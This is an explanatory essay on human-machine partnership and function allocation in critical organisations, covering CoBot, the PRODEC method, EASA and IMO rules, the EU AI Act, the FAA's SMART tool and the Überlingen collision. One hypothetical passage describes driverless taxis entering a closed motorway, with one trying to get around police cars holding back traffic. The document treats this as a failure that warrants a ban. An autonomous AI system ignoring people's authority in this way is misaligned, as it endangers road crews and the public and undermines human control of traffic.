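Inga and colleagues quote a definition of shared control in which either partner could do the task alone under ideal circumstances. A driver can steer without assistance, so sharing the wheel does not by itself make the driver and the system dependent on each other. They could still be symbiotic in a weaker sense if each needed the other to reach a certain standard, such as staying in the lane in fog. An organisation that describes its system as symbiotic should say which kind of dependence it means.

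Teaming does not require dependence either. If the firefighter could search every room alone in time, the robot would still be a useful teammate, but the search would not depend on it.

### A test with four conditions

These definitions suggest four conditions that an organisation can check:

1. Mutual dependence: the result gets worse if either the person or the machine stops contributing.
2. Shared understanding: each can predict well enough what the other will do and adjust to it.
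3. A joint gain: the two together do better than the person alone and better than the machine alone.
4. Felt partnership: the person experiences the work as joint work, and not as watching or serving a machine.

The first two conditions concern how the partners work together, and the third concerns the results. The fourth applies only to the person, and an operator's answers can establish it. Anything a machine says about partnership is not evidence that the first three conditions hold.

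An autopilot partly meets the first condition. It needs a pilot to choose the destination and to take over when its sensors fail, and a pilot on a long flight holds the aircraft level less steadily without it. An ordinary autopilot fails the second condition because it holds the height and heading it receives without any model of what the pilot is trying to achieve, and pilots sometimes misjudge what it will do next. It is better described as a machine under supervisory control than as a partner, though it can still be reliable and useful.

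Whether a doctor and an AI that drafts diagnoses depend on each other is determined by how the hospital uses the AI. If both read the same scan and the doctor signs the AI's draft, the AI can produce its answer without the doctor, and the doctor may add nothing to its accuracy. If the AI instead suggests two possible diseases and identifies the physical sign that would distinguish them, and the doctor examines the patient and reports the finding, each supplies something the other lacks. The doctor must still know what the AI has already taken into account. In the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists lacked this shared understanding and counted the same evidence twice. The hospital would also have to measure how much the two gain by working together.

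### A robot that asks for help

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) defines a symbiotic relationship as one in which a robot performs tasks for people and they help it in return. Neither directs the other's actions, and they coordinate only when one needs help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a mobile robot, CoBot, for this kind of relationship. CoBot took visitors to their meetings. It could plan a route through a building the visitors did not know, but it had no arms, so it relied on people to open doors and put coffee on it. When it lost track of where it was, it asked the visitor to mark the spot on a map.

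The researchers tested four rules for when the robot, CoBot, should ask for help, using a schedule of twelve meetings over about 818 metres. CoBot keeps many estimates of its position. Depending on the rule, it asked when the estimates were too spread out, when they called for different next moves, when either was true, or only when both were.

| When CoBot asked for its position | Questions | Time waiting for answers (seconds) | Time driving (seconds) |
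|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,666 |
| Estimates spread out and next move unclear | 8 | 64 | 1,547 |
| Estimates spread out | 25 | 200 | 1,523 |
| Next move unclear | 38 | 304 | 1,495 |
| Either one | 62 | 496 | 1,511 |

Asking eight questions saved CoBot 119 seconds of driving but added 64 seconds of waiting. With short stops to replan included, it finished in 1,653 seconds, compared with 1,692 without help and 2,015 with 62 questions. The best saving was only 39 seconds in 28 minutes, which a few more people in the corridor could have cancelled. The experiment is better evidence that too many requests slow the robot down than that a few speed it up.

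Five real visitors then used CoBot for four meetings each. Four thought it asked for help too often, but four would use it again, and the fifth would if it asked fewer questions. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that the robot should consider how much each person minds being asked.

A later version served a whole building. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes two weeks in which CoBot-2 ran for two hours every weekday on four floors. People used a website to have it carry messages, parcels and snacks. The robot asked whoever was at the lift to press the buttons, hold the door and say when it had reached the right floor. If nobody helped within five minutes, it emailed the researchers.

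CoBot-2 completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent 1 hour and 2 minutes waiting for help with the lift and 1 hour and 18 minutes waiting for the people at the start or end of a task. Together, these waits took up about a quarter of its working time. Such delays may be acceptable when delivering snacks, but a hospital could not send urgent blood that way. Rosenthal and Veloso propose in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* that a robot with nobody nearby should go to an occupied office and fetch someone, which would shorten some waits but interrupt people's work.

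The robots kept operating well beyond these trials. *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 four CoBots had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres in three years.

CoBot depends on people more than they depend on it. Someone who wants a parcel delivered upstairs can carry it there. Occupants who had never booked the robot also helped it in and out of the lift, and they got nothing back at that moment. Veloso and colleagues argue that people help so that the robot will be available to them as well. The relationship is then mutual for the building as a whole, but not for each helper. The passer-by at the lift is there to help the machine, which is close to what Licklider refused to call symbiosis. The visitor who would otherwise have searched the corridors is a better example of a partner.

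### Designing a partner with expert operators

A person at a lift can help CoBot without training, but a pilot and an assistant in a cockpit must coordinate under pressure. In *The machine as a partner*, Boy and colleagues describe PRODEC, a method for designing such partnerships. The name combines "procedural" and "declarative". A procedural scenario describes the work step by step, while a declarative one lists the functions of each person and machine, when each function applies and what resources it needs.

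The method has seven steps:

1. Experts describe their work, and designers break it down into tasks.
2. The designers identify the functions that the tasks require and propose who should perform them.
3. They build a prototype.
4. The experts use it in a simulator.
5. The designers compare what happened with what they had planned, and look for functions that nobody had foreseen.
6. They revise the task analysis.
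7. They return to step 2 unless the results are already satisfactory.

The main advantage of this approach over allocating tasks from a list is that it repeats the cycle. Experts often cannot say in an interview what help they will need, because the need arises only when they work with the new machine.

In the French project MOHICAN, the team used PRODEC to design a virtual assistant for fighter pilots. From pilots' accounts, they identified three processes that run throughout a mission, such as flying the aircraft, and eight temporary ones, such as avoiding a threat from the ground. They used these to define 21 functions. Three pilots then flew simulated missions of about an hour in five rounds, which became harder each time. The pilots could make spoken requests to the assistant, and a hidden person supplied some of the voice functions. The team developed three versions of the assistant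 during the project.

The first round showed that pilots needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading, so the designers added them. Pilots trusted the assistant to give these reminders when missions were easy, but their trust fell sharply when the scenario became harder and took up more of their attention. A partner that pilots trust only on easy missions is of limited use. In response, the designers added a running estimate of the pilot's workload to the last version. Boy and colleagues report that this estimate agreed closely with heart-rate measurements.

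To judge the partnership, the team scored whether the crew completed the mission, how they managed fuel and time, and how much risk they took. The team also tracked the pilots' eyes to see whether they had used what the assistant told them. It assessed most of the other criteria, such as how transparent or flexible the assistant was, through interviews and questionnaires.

The project shows that PRODEC can uncover a missing function, but not that pilots fly better with the resulting partner. Only three pilots took part, and the missions, the assistant and the pilots' familiarity with it all changed from round to round, so nobody can attribute a change in trust or performance to the design alone. Boy and colleagues call the study essentially methodological and the method a work in progress.

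They also chose the word "partner" over "teammate". They use "teammate" for a member of the team and "partner" for one associated with the team in a common activity. The difference is slight, but "partner" can describe a machine that works with the crew without having a crew member's standing.

### Tool or partner

Some researchers reject the idea that machines are partners. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, explicitly disagrees with coactive design and writes that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". On this view, designers who stop thinking of the computer as a colleague will make better use of what computers do well, such as fast calculation, advanced sensors and displays full of information, and will be clearer about what people are responsible for.

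Shneiderman blames the scale of levels of automation for the belief that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes treating the two as separate dimensions and usually aiming for a high degree of both. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. Full computer control suits devices that must act immediately, such as airbags and pacemakers, while full human control suits activities that people want to master, such as playing the piano.

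Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX software that contributed to two crashes. The software relied on a single sensor, the manual did not describe the software, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple device could prevent. For example, an interlock on jet aircraft stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

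The interlock also complicates the argument, because a device that blocks a pilot's command is under human control only in the sense that people designed it, tested it and told the pilots about it. Someone who favours partnership could accept it for the same reasons. The two sides agree on much of the practical advice, since both want operators to see what a machine is doing and to be able to direct it. They differ more over what to encourage operators to expect from a machine. An operator who thinks of a system as a colleague may assume that it will detect a problem and warn them, which an ordinary tool does not do.

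A broader version of the objection is harder to defend now that machines outperform most people at many demanding tasks, including some diagnosis. Shneiderman (2021) urged readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human intelligence, creativity and responsibility. The point about responsibility, however, does not depend on what machines can do. In the book extract *Hitting the Books*, Shneiderman argues that computers are not responsible participants, legally or morally. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) also insists that AI is a tool, in reply to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called it an agent because it can make decisions by itself.

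Ten researchers tried to resolve the dispute in *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026. According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from the German research centre RC Trust, they separate three questions: what a system does, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it should have. For example, a drug pump might choose most doses, as a doctor used to, while nurses regard it as ordinary equipment and the hospital forbids it to start a dangerous drug without approval. Answering one question doesn't answer the others, so a nurse who calls the pump a tool and an engineer who calls it a partner may both be right.

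The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but other research suggests that the separation is useful. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge workers approach conversational AI as a tool but interact with it in ways that resemble social contact, and that what they said about the relationship often differed from how they behaved. An employer therefore cannot learn how operators treat a system by asking them what it is, or change how they treat it simply by calling it a tool in the manual.

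Calling a machine a teammate may not help either. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI as a teammate, a support or a tool, warns that use of the word "teammate" has outpaced the evidence. People who saw an AI as a teammate were more willing to accept it, but presenting it as one was linked to lower acceptance on some measures after controlling for how much people believed the AI had a mind. Organisations would do better to let operators form their own view by working with the system.

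### When the machine no longer needs the person

With a single update, engineers can end a machine's need for human help, whereas biological partners usually cannot redesign each other. CoBot-2 at first asked people which floor the lift had reached. Veloso and colleagues then taught it to find the lift's number display with its camera, zoom in and identify the floor from the last three images, and to ask a person only if this failed. A robot with arms could also press the buttons. Each improvement makes the robot more useful and reduces people's part in its work.

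The same can happen in a control room. After an update, the operator may have fewer software errors to correct but depend on the software more, because their manual skills fade. The mutual dependence has then become one-sided. If the organisation still calls it symbiosis, it may overlook that nobody could run the plant when the software fails.

People stay necessary for longer where they contribute something other than a second opinion. A technician can go and look at a pump that has no working sensor. Operators may also have to deal with the very unlikely events that Licklider assigned to them, whose combined probability is often far from negligible. Suppose that 1,000 different faults are outside the software's abilities, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given shift. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is

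1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

or about one shift in eleven. That is often enough to need an operator, but not often enough to keep one in practice.

A rule may require a person even when the task does not need one. If a hospital still requires a doctor's approval when the doctor no longer improves the diagnosis, the doctor's role is oversight, and the hospital should judge the arrangement by whether the doctor can detect and stop a dangerous decision.

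After each major update, an organisation can run a simple simulator trial to check whether its operators and machine still depend on each other. The machine handles a set of cases alone, the operators handle the same cases alone, and the two handle them together. If the machine does as well alone as it does with the operators, even in rare cases, the task no longer needs them. Operators who can't cope without the machine need practice, whether or not the organisation keeps the partnership.

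### Evidence that symbiosis improves results

Inga and colleagues conjecture that symbiotic systems perform better. Saurbier and colleagues have designed a concept for testing their account, in which a person would work with a simulated machine in mixed reality while instruments record the person's behaviour and bodily responses. So far, the four dimensions are mainly a guide to what researchers should measure.

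CoBot provides the most direct evidence of mutual help. People helped it do things it could not do alone, such as changing floors, and it saved them trips. But the researchers did not measure whether the occupants got more work done overall after accounting for the time they spent helping the robot. Results from an office also do not show what would happen in a cockpit, where a delayed answer could be fatal.

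The research on human-AI pairs is much larger and supports the general idea less, since pairs on average do worse than the better partner alone. Pairs seem to do better when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task, which is the most encouraging result for symbiosis in this research. That is consistent with Licklider's division of work, but it could also mean that a clear division is enough, without shared understanding or a feeling of partnership.

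An experiment could separate these explanations. All crews would use the same software and divide tasks with it in the same way, but only half would have a display showing what the software expects to happen next and what it assumes the crew will do. The researchers would compare both groups with crews working alone and the software working alone, and include failures that neither could handle alone. If the display improved the results, designers would have evidence that shared understanding itself helps. If it only made crews feel more like partners, an employer might still want it to improve the job, but could not claim that it improved safety.

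## Authority and responsibility in critical organisations

The organisation decides whether the operator or the machine may overrule the other, and who answers for an accident. A shipping company, for example, can let software steer a ship and still hold a person responsible for avoiding collisions, but this works only if that person can intervene in time.

### Who may decide, who must act and who answers

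Authority is permission to make or override a decision. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task gets done, whoever does it. Accountability is the obligation to explain the result and accept the consequences. The master of a traditional ship has most of each. On an uncrewed cargo ship, the software may have authority to change course while a master ashore is responsible for safe navigation. After a collision, investigators would question both the master and the company.

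Engineers can give software the authority to act without anyone's approval. A person or company must still answer for every decision the software makes, because software cannot be held accountable through the loss of a licence or the payment of damages.

Suppose a master ashore supervises several ships, and an alarm reports a fishing boat ahead of one of them. The ship must start turning within 60 seconds. The master needs 15 seconds to open that ship's display, 35 to work out where the boat is heading, and 20 to choose a turn and send the command by satellite. The command arrives 10 seconds too late. The master had the authority to override the software and the responsibility to avoid the boat, and will be accountable for the collision, but had no way to prevent it. A person can intervene only if

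t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < t(available)

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a code for autonomous ships. In a legal analysis of the code, *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz uses the term "capability gap" for cases in which someone has a responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out.

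The company could close the gap by making the alarm sound earlier, although that would probably cause more false alarms. It could also let the software slow the ship while the master decides. If it does neither, it is more responsible for the collision than the master, because it chose the alarm setting and the number of ships. The IMO's code leaves liability open, so a court might not agree.

Moving the master ashore may also affect how cautious the master is. Seaways' *MASS*, an article in a magazine for seafarers, argues that the instinct for self-preservation is a major safety factor, since masters often refuse to leave port in bad weather. A master ashore could still lose their licence but would not be at risk of drowning. Companies that move masters ashore should therefore let them refuse to sail without penalty.

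### Function allocation as a formal step

Regulators increasingly want organisations to write down who does what and to justify it. Their rules differ in legal force and in age.

| Rules | Field | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0711, Revision 3 | US nuclear plants | Review guide from 2012, in use |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) framework for AI | European aviation | Partly guidance, partly proposals |
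| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | High-risk AI in the EU | Law, but not yet applicable |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Cargo ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 |

The five control-room tasks came from NUREG-0711, the guide NRC staff use when a company applies to build or run a nuclear plant or to change its licence. An older edition, NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2004), divides the review into twelve elements. Function allocation comes after a study of operating experience and before the analysis of tasks, staffing, displays, procedures and training. Each later element depends on the allocation. If designers leave a relief valve to the operator, they must also provide someone to open it, a display that shows its position, and training.

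Revision 3 was still the newest edition on the NRC's list in April 2025, so the guide predates today's AI. Its method works best when designers can specify exactly what the automation will do. In a paper for an Asian and Pacific aviation conference, the European aviation regulator EASA (2026) explains that this is difficult for systems that learn from data, because their behaviour depends heavily on their training data and requirements may not describe it fully. The agency sorts AI into four levels according to its relationship with the person using it. The examples below are hypothetical.

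| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct link to a user or a decision | Software cleans up radar data |
| 1 | Helps a person to get information, analyse it or decide | Software suggests a turn to a controller |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Software sends routine turns while a controller supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A drone inspects a power line with nobody watching |

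In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it proposed guidance that extends to Level 3. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

The evidence a developer must provide depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the AI. EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That is sensible when the verification is real, but it also gives a company a reason to assign someone a check that exists only on paper. An engineer who has to verify 400 results in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the company is relying on the tool, even if its procedures require full verification. EASA seems aware of this danger, as it warns that putting a human "in the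 loop" is not enough and advises authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

Article 14 of the AI Act similarly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and many medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. The oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and the Act does not require a person to approve every decision. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital would not meet that standard if its nurses could press a stop button but faced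 discipline for using it.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association. Aircraft come under aviation law instead, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal to bring the Act's requirements into that law. An aircraft in flight cannot simply halt when someone presses a stop button, so its designers have to provide another safe condition, such as level flight under the pilot's control.

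IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has the most detailed rules on allocation. It uses "agent" to mean a person or software, and divides control into the same four stages as the model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. For each way of operating the ship, the owner should state which functions are autonomous or remote, which agent performs each one, which agent supervises it and where those agents are. A summary of the allocation accompanies the ship's safety certificate, so an inspector can compare the summary with what happens on board.

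Under the code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and can intervene. The master may work ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The ship should store its data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the software's decisions. Investigators could then work out whether a master who failed to intervene could have done so.

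The IMO adopted the voluntary code in May 2026. It plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Several countries' delegations considered that unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee also decided that the code did not yet need separate rules on how a master may delegate tasks, and postponed a proposal on interaction between people and automation until countries have gained experience with the code. The code is therefore clearer about dividing work between a ship's software and its master than about how the master may share that work with colleagues.

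### An AI tool for American air traffic

In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced SMART, an AI tool that leaves control of aircraft to people but still affects their work. Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and may not discover that their plans clash until flights are at the gate or in the air, according to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. The tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and recommend schedule changes. For instance, if 40 aircraft are due to land in an hour when storms will leave room for 25, it might suggest holding 15 at their departure airports.

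The FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract in June and began limited use of the tool around Washington on 21 September. Belmore (2026) reports in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* that FAA staff review every recommendation, and that the leaders of each air traffic facility can accept or decline its scheduling suggestions. The tool cannot direct aircraft, and controllers still keep them apart and instruct pilots. It would probably be at Level 1 on EASA's scale.

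Don Beyer, a Democratic member of Congress whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the new AI air traffic control tool to be suspended on the day it started. He had learned that nobody had consulted controllers about the design or trained them to use it. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that in early October Beyer described a conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, that had eased some of these worries. A week later, Beyer joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking for a pause. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers objected that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some front-line staff had received only a few days' notice or none. They also worried that overworked staff would rely on the tool too much, and noted that the FAA had chosen a region where a midair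 collision had killed 67 people the year before.

Officials answered mainly by describing how little authority the tool has. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" and insisted that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Bedford expected better tools to lead to much better decisions. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, had also seen a need for such a system. In April, he stressed that people would continue to separate aircraft, but welcomed help with managing the airspace before the day begins (AVweb, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*).

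The officials addressed the fear that software will direct aircraft, but not the complaints about testing and training. A planning tool can also make a controller's job harder without directing any aircraft. If it overestimates how many flights a sector can handle and a facility's leaders accept the plan, a controller must separate the extra aircraft. The leaders then have authority over the schedule, while the controller is responsible for its consequences. The lawmakers recognised this problem and asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their leaders have accepted it, and whether the FAA records such overrides.

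OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that sceptics wonder whether the technology, which began as a tool for airline dispatchers, can manage the whole country's traffic. The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate the tool for 90 days, until around 20 December, before expanding it, and asked what would count as success. Fewer delays alone would be a poor measure, because the FAA could reduce them by sending controllers more traffic than they can comfortably handle. The evaluation should also count how often a sector exceeds its planned limit, compared with similar days without the tool.

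### A good average and one bad kind of failure

A regulator may have to withdraw a function from a machine even when the machine's overall record is good. Suppose a company's driverless taxis have a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. Several then drive into a stretch of motorway closed for construction, and one tries to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator bars the taxis from motorways and lets them continue operating in the city.

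The injury figure is not enough to judge the ban, because it is an average over all the company's driving, and a car with an excellent record on ordinary roads can still be dangerous near a road crew. The figure also leaves out near misses, such as a car driving through a closure and passing within metres of someone on foot. Even so, the ban may lead to more injuries if passengers who would have taken a driverless taxi on the motorway now travel with human drivers.

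There are two other reasons to treat the failure more seriously than an ordinary mistake. The taxis share software, so the same flaw can recur throughout the fleet until engineers fix it, whereas a human driver's decision to ignore a barrier is limited to that driver. The taxi that tries to pass the police cars also does not yield to the authority of people outside it. Even if the taxis rarely crash, a city cannot run its roads safely unless officers can stop traffic.

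Such a ban is a form of function allocation, because it withdraws one function and leaves the rest. Whether it should last depends on how the taxis behave in closures and how often they crash on motorways. The company could provide evidence on the first point by staging hundreds of closures on a test track, with officers directing traffic in different ways.

### From one operator to a whole organisation

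Most experiments on trust and reliance put one person in front of one machine. Researchers can then measure exactly how that person responds, but the results may not hold for a crew. Suppose a controller working alone catches 90 per cent of the software's wrong recommendations. If a second controller checks just as carefully and independently, the two together miss 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches 70 per cent, they miss 9 per cent, almost as many as the 10 per cent that one careful controller misses. Researchers cannot tell from an experiment with one person which of these will happen.

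The students who inspected simulated products in the laboratory had no boss and could reject any recommendation without consequences for themselves. A controller who rejects a plan that the facility's leaders have accepted contradicts the people who decide on promotions. If the organisation also disciplines staff for failed overrides but not for following bad advice, operators will probably override less than the laboratory results predict.

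Another difference arises when one operator supervises several machines, because they may need attention at the same time. Suppose each autonomous ship needs a person's attention 5 per cent of the time, at random moments. An operator with two ships faces simultaneous demands 0.25 per cent of the time, or less than 4 minutes a day. With six ships, the figure is 3.3 per cent, or about 47 minutes a day. Tripling the number of ships makes simultaneous demands about 13 times as common, and the real increase may be larger because one storm can affect several ships at once. Under the IMO's code, regulators may need to review a control centre's approval when the centre adds even a second ship.

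The sociotechnical approach treats people, technology and the organisation as one system and designs them together. It grew out of research in British coal mines. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-getting*, studied what happened when mines introduced conveyors and coal-cutting machinery. Small groups of miners had previously done the whole job. Under the new method, managers divided it between three shifts, each with its own specialised tasks, so bad work on one shift caused problems for the next. The machines did not require that division, which caused much of the trouble.

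A modern control room must decide which person should do a task as well as whether a person or a machine should do it. If software takes over routine monitoring, the organisation could halve each operator's workload, or it could assign one operator to watch the software while another practises manual control. Both arrangements automate the same amount of work, but they would affect skill and recovery differently. Function allocation methods that consider only "human" and "machine" do not capture this difference.

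Under this approach, allocation should also begin early. Once an agency has signed a contract and fixed a launch date, controllers can ask for better displays but will find it hard to change the tool's purpose. Staff who first hear of the tool a few days before the launch cannot influence its displays or its purpose. In a related point about nuclear plants, Joe and colleagues criticised allocation methods for neglecting how teams work.

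Different groups also notice different risks. Airlines know how a late schedule change affects their crews, controllers know when a sector feels unmanageable, and airport authorities know how many aircraft can wait on the ground. Their interests conflict as well. Airlines gain most from fewer delays, and controllers may resist changes that threaten their jobs. At the IMO, the Cook Islands asked how the organisation would help the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, who would have to find other work. Consultation reveals such conflicts before the design is fixed, though it cannot remove them.

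The sociotechnical approach is better at identifying whom to involve and what to consider than at determining which arrangement to choose. It is also difficult to test, because few organisations can run two arrangements side by side. Simulator tests can provide some of the evidence if they involve a full crew, including the supervisor, and cover a shift change and a disagreement over whether to follow the software. The experiments with nuclear crews at Halden came closer to this than most, although they did not test such disagreements.

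### Whether a human must always have the last word

Many people hold, with good reason, that a person must always be able to overrule a machine. A person can recognise a situation that the designers never imagined, and can take responsibility for a decision in a way that software cannot. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when pilots do not know how to override the automation.

But the claim can mean several things. If it means that a person must approve every action, it is wrong wherever an action is needed before anyone could approve it. For example, if a reactor's automatic shutdown required approval, the plant would be unprotected until the operator responded.

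A weaker version would allow the machine to act first, as long as a person can override it at any moment. The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 counts against this version. A passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude, and a controller in Zurich told the jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, the two planes' collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated advice for the jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

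The systems were right, but a human instruction overrode them. Speed was part of the problem. Another part was that the two systems had coordinated opposite manoeuvres, so overruling one made the other's advice dangerous. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots therefore keep final authority in a narrow set of cases, and controllers no longer have it.

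The controller, too, was clearly accountable without having the means to act. German investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had been covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers tolerated. Maintenance work had switched off the visual collision warning and disrupted the telephones. The controller did not know what the onboard systems had advised. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, including managers, and acquitted four others. The court thus held some of the people with authority over staffing and equipment accountable, but only after the accident.

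The same tension exists in the IMO's code, under which crew and remote operators are expected always to be ready to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody can guarantee this when a collision is 20 seconds away or the satellite link has failed. Friedman (2026), a legal scholar working from a draft, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code seems to contradict itself because it defines autonomous functions as free of human intervention but requires human oversight of them.

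Much of the contradiction disappears if people and software have authority over different things and at different times. The software can choose a turn within limits that people have approved, while the master can stop the voyage or take over the navigation. The code also covers situations in which the master cannot intervene. A ship that can no longer operate within its limits should enter a "fallback state" that its owner has defined and tested in advance, such as stopping and holding its position. If communication fails after a security breach, the ship should enter this state by itself, which gives the software final authority until the link is restored, although people have already decided what it will do.

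This suggests that people should set the limits of a machine's authority in advance and be able to withdraw it, but need not be able to reverse each action as it happens. Designers should still provide an override wherever a person has time to use it and may know something that the machine does not. The IMO's code calls for a ship's override to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides, because an override that runs through faulty software may fail along with it.

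An organisation can find out where operators have that time by staging failures without warning and recording how long they take to notice, understand and act. If a crew usually needs 70 seconds and only 60 are available, the organisation should give the crew more time or formally assign the decision to the machine. If it chooses the machine, the managers who approved the machine's limits should be accountable for what it does within those limits.
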